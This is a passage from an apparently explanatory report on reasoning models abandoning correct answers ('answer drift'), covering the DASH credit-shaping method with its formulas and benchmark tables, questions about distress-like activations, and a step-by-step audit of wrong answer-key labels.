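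The right fix depends on the cause, as the printed example shows. Opus 5 was working on a probability problem with two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5, and switched between them 30 times before choosing one. The working does not settle the answer here, unlike in the triangle problem, where it does and the model fails to write it. The model's arguments are partly about which reading the writer of the problem intended, for example that 2/5 makes more use of the information given. Correcting a wrong number would not fix this problem, which needs new wording or a key that accepts both answers.

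#### Text, activations and distress

Thrashing transcripts often contain expressions of anger or panic, and some of the corresponding internal features are also active. Across 40 examples from Mythos Preview, activations linked to words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer and returned to normal when it recovered. These observations don't establish whether the model feels anything.

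On one reading, the conflict between the answer a model computes and the one it is compelled to give is a plausible source of bad experience. Opus 4.6 made this argument when Anthropic interviewed it, though Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the interviewed instances. On the other reading, the model has learned how people write when they keep making the same slip, and the activations help it produce that kind of text. The panic feature was also active in many long traces without any expressed distress, which fits either reading. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude. Testers can count how often a model abandons a correct answer without first resolving these questions.

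### How a wrong label differs from a convention

The label of 48 is a single wrong entry in a training set, and it is evidence only of a mistake in the answer key. The conventional answer to the shirt problem, $30, appears because many exercises have the same form, and it is correct for the original question. A model that gives some weight to $30 is therefore using real evidence about what people usually ask.

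A developer can correct a wrong label, but deleting every exercise that teaches the conventional answer of $30 would remove correct information. The model instead has to learn to notice when the problem has changed. Training on reversed problems is meant to teach this, though the experiment described earlier measured only accuracy, not whether the model noticed the change.

An answer learned from a training label and a convention learned from ordinary text may look alike inside the model. Either can make the model strongly expect an answer as soon as it reads the question, and the activation oracle's description of 48 as the standard answer would also fit a real convention. To tell them apart, a developer can test a version of the model saved before reinforcement learning began. If that version rarely favours 48 and the trained one often does, the label is the likely source. A convention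 learned from ordinary text should already be present in the earlier version, and in models from other developers.

Some cases belong to both kinds. An error in a published answer key can spread through copied datasets until many models learn it. The equation that Jang and colleagues print, with the false solution x = −1, could become such a case if developers trained models on its reference answer.

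### Giving different credit to parts of a trace

Even when the answer key is correct, GRPO penalises a sound derivation along with the model's later switch to the conventional answer. Lee and colleagues designed a method called DASH (Drift-Aware advantage SHaping) to separate the two.

DASH first lists the answers a trace commits to, in order: â₁, â₂, …, â_K. With a* as the correct answer, answer drift as defined earlier means that

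â_K ≠ a*, and âᵢ = a* for some i < K.

The positions of these answers then divide the trace into segments. A segment that ends at a correct answer gets positive credit, and one that ends at a wrong answer gets negative credit. The text before the first stated answer forms a separate opening segment. With A as the ordinary GRPO advantage, the credit for each token is:

- **In a segment that ends at a correct answer:** |A| × d. The factor d starts at 1 and shrinks each time the model confirms the same correct answer again, down to a fixed minimum. This keeps training from rewarding endless rechecking.
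- **In a segment that ends at a wrong answer:** −|A| × w. The factor w starts at 1 and grows steadily through the segment up to a cap of 3, which it reaches two-thirds of the way through.
- **In the opening segment:** the ordinary advantage if the final answer is correct, a small positive credit (with a factor of 0.1) if the trace drifted, and nothing if the trace never stated a correct answer.

The table applies these rules to two possible traces for the reversed shirt problem, whose correct answer is $40. As in the earlier GRPO example, four of sixteen attempts are correct, so A is +1.73 for a correct trace and −0.58 for a wrong one.

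| Answers in the trace | Part of the trace | GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30 | Up to the first 40 | −0.58 | +0.06 |
| 40, 30 | From 40 to 30 | −0.58 | −0.58, growing to −1.73 |
| 40, 30, 40 | Up to the first 40 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 40, 30, 40 | From 40 to 30 | +1.73 | −1.73, growing to −5.20 |
| 40, 30, 40 | From 30 back to 40 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

In the first trace, DASH no longer penalises the derivation of $40, but rewards it only slightly. In the second, DASH penalises the detour to $30 even though the trace ends correctly, and still rewards the return to $40.

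The table leaves out one more component, a partial reward for traces that drift. Before computing the advantages, DASH adds

δ × (1 − length after the drift / total length)

to the reward for a wrong answer, where δ is a fixed amount. A trace that drifts in its last fifth gets 0.8δ, while one that drifts halfway through gets 0.5δ. This also gives the model something to learn from when all sixteen attempts end wrong but one of them found the right answer on the way. Plain GRPO would give all sixteen the same reward and learn nothing.

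DASH does not check whether the replacement answer is conventional, so a switch from $40 to $30 gets the same penalty as a switch from $40 to $37.50. It also finds answers by searching for stock phrases, so it is subject to that method's errors.

#### Effects on accuracy

Lee and colleagues tested DASH mainly on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, which they trained on about 16,500 mathematics problems. They combined DASH with GRPO and with DR-GRPO, a variant that removes GRPO's length bias. GRPO divides each trace's loss by the trace's length, so it penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. DR-GRPO uses the same divisor for every trace and does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation.

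The table shows accuracy in percent. For the two AIME sets, it is an average over 32 attempts per problem.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.65 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 56.95 |
| GRPO with a bonus for brevity | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.88 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.48 |
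| DR-GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.13 |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.45 |

DASH raised the average by 0.5 points with GRPO and by 1.3 with DR-GRPO. The best combination, DASH with DR-GRPO, does not use the growing penalty. The researchers fixed w at 1 because they judged that DR-GRPO already discourages length.

DASH should have helped most on AIME 2025, which the researchers identify as the benchmark where models most often drift from correct to wrong answers. It improved on GRPO there, but with DR-GRPO it lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that DASH achieved the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but their own results contradict this. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and 2.8 points is less than one problem's worth of attempts, so neither the claim nor the drop deserves much weight.

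The researchers also removed components of the GRPO version of DASH one at a time. Average accuracy fell to 54.6% without the partial reward, 55.3% without the growing penalty, 56.7% without the special treatment of the opening segment, and 56.8% without the shrinking credit for repeated confirmations. All four are below plain GRPO's 56.95%. Either DASH needs every component to improve on plain GRPO, or the differences between training runs are about as large as the gain.

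Results on other models are more encouraging. Adding DASH to GRPO raised the average from 58.9% to 60.4% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and from 45.4% to 49.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. However, the Nemotron model scored 1.7 points lower on the easier MATH-500 problems than it did with no extra training.

#### Shorter traces and fewer lost answers

DASH did not make models finish sooner, although the paper's title, *Know When to Stop*, suggests that it does. Traces from DR-GRPO with DASH differed in length by only 0.03% from those from DR-GRPO alone.

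The wording of the traces changed instead. Phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "let me try another way", fell from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace. Phrases that report a contradiction, such as "can't be right", rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Lee and colleagues interpret the rise as better self-checking, since accuracy also rose on three of the four benchmarks. In correct traces, the model noted and resolved a contradiction about twice as often with DASH as with GRPO (0.92 times per trace against 0.47).

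These counts come from searches for fixed phrases. The search for changes of approach includes the word "alternatively", which can introduce a harmless second method. A model could therefore use fewer of these phrases and still abandon just as many correct answers, or keep using them and abandon fewer. A direct test would run the model on the same problems before and after training and compare the share of traces that drift.

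The brevity bonus gives every correct trace an extra reward based only on length, with the largest going to the shortest correct trace in the group. Average accuracy was no better than with plain GRPO, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was two points lower than with no extra training. The researchers attribute this to a weaker ability to correct wrong intermediate answers. Shortening traces would probably not have helped much anyway, since even an ideal stopping rule added only about two points for the small DeepSeek models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

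The motivation for DASH includes repeated calculation as well as length. When Lee and colleagues grouped the Nemotron model's AIME 2024 traces by length, wrong traces recalculated the same numbers more often than correct ones in every group except the longest. In the shortest group, the rate was 14.6 times per 100 words for wrong traces and 4.9 for correct ones. Harder problems could produce both the recalculation and the errors, so the pattern does not prove that rechecking caused the errors.

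Two examples in the paper, both AIME 2025 problems, come closer to the error itself. The original model found the correct solution to each, moved away from it, and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. After training with DASH, the model checked its solution once and kept it. The original model lost the correct answers but did not override them, because it never gave a conventional answer in their place.

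#### When the label is wrong

DASH makes a correct answer key more important, because it uses the key to judge every answer in the trace, not only the last one. If the triangle problem were wrongly labelled 48, DASH would teach the model to abandon its correct answer of 24, which is the behaviour the method was meant to prevent. It would treat a switch from 24 to 48 as a successful correction and give that segment positive credit. It would penalise every segment in which the model returned to 24, with larger penalties towards the end. A trace that correctly ended with 24 after mentioning 48 would count as answer drift.

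Lee and colleagues used training problems that came with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which a program had checked against the answer key. This check should filter out some problems with wrong answers in the key, because a strong model seldom arrives at the same wrong answer by chance. It helps less if DeepSeek-R1 had already learned those wrong answers.

### Auditing the labels

A developer who suspects that training has caused lost answers should check the key before changing the training method. The audit could run as follows:

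1. **Collect suspect problems.** Look for problems where the model's usual derived answer differs from the label, and for traces with repeated switches or outbursts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative affect to find badly framed training tasks.
2. **Recompute the labels without showing them to the solver.** Use a program where possible, or models that have not trained on these problems. A model that has learned 48 may simply repeat it.
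3. **Have a person settle the disagreements.** Mark each label as right, wrong or ambiguous, or the problem as impossible.
4. **Compare derived answers with rewarded answers.** For each wrong label, read a sample of traces and record what the working reaches, what the model finally gives, and which of the two earned the reward.
5. **Correct the key and retrain.** Start from a version of the model saved before it trained on the wrong labels. Correcting the key does not by itself remove an answer the model has already learned.
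6. **Test for lost answers and for useful self-correction.** Use problems that played no part in the training, with an audited key.

The second and third steps need care because most disagreements will be the solver's mistakes. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong and that a solver gets 90% of problems right. It will disagree with about 980 of the 9,800 correct labels and with nearly all of the 200 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the disagreements will involve a bad label. Replacing every disputed label with the solver's answer would make about 980 correct labels wrong and fix at most 200.

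A second solver narrows the search. Suppose both solvers have the same accuracy, make their mistakes independently on the wrongly labelled problems, and give the same wrong answer on 1% of the correctly labelled ones. If the developer examines only problems where the solvers agree with each other but not with the key, a person has about 260 problems to check, of which 162 (62%) have wrong labels and 98 are false alarms. This misses 38 wrong labels, which is a reason to also check problems where traces show repeated switching.

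The fourth step shows what the model has learned from the bad labels. If the traces contain false steps that lead to 48, the model has learned to rationalise the label. If it derives 24 but answers 48, it has learned to abandon its own derivation. If it derives 24 and gives that answer despite the label, the damage on that problem may be small so far.

For the fifth step, the developer should also retrain a second copy from the same starting point with the original key. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the additional training rather than the corrected labels. The developer can test a method such as DASH the same way, by training one copy with it and one without.

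The last step needs two rates, one for lost answers and one for corrections. The table shows invented results for 500 traces before and after retraining. The first column of results matches the earlier override-rate example.

| Result (invented) | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First adopted answer correct | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, final answer wrong | 24 (8%) | 9 (3%) |
| First adopted answer wrong or absent | 200 | 200 |
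| Of these, final answer correct | 90 (45%) | 60 (30%) |
| Overall accuracy | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Retraining prevented 15 lost answers but eliminated 30 corrections, so the model became less accurate. A developer who counted only lost answers would wrongly conclude that retraining had worked. To find the reason for the drop, the developer can have both versions of the model continue the same traces from a wrong intermediate answer. If the retrained version recovers less often, training has weakened its self-correction, and the penalty for changing answers is probably too strong.
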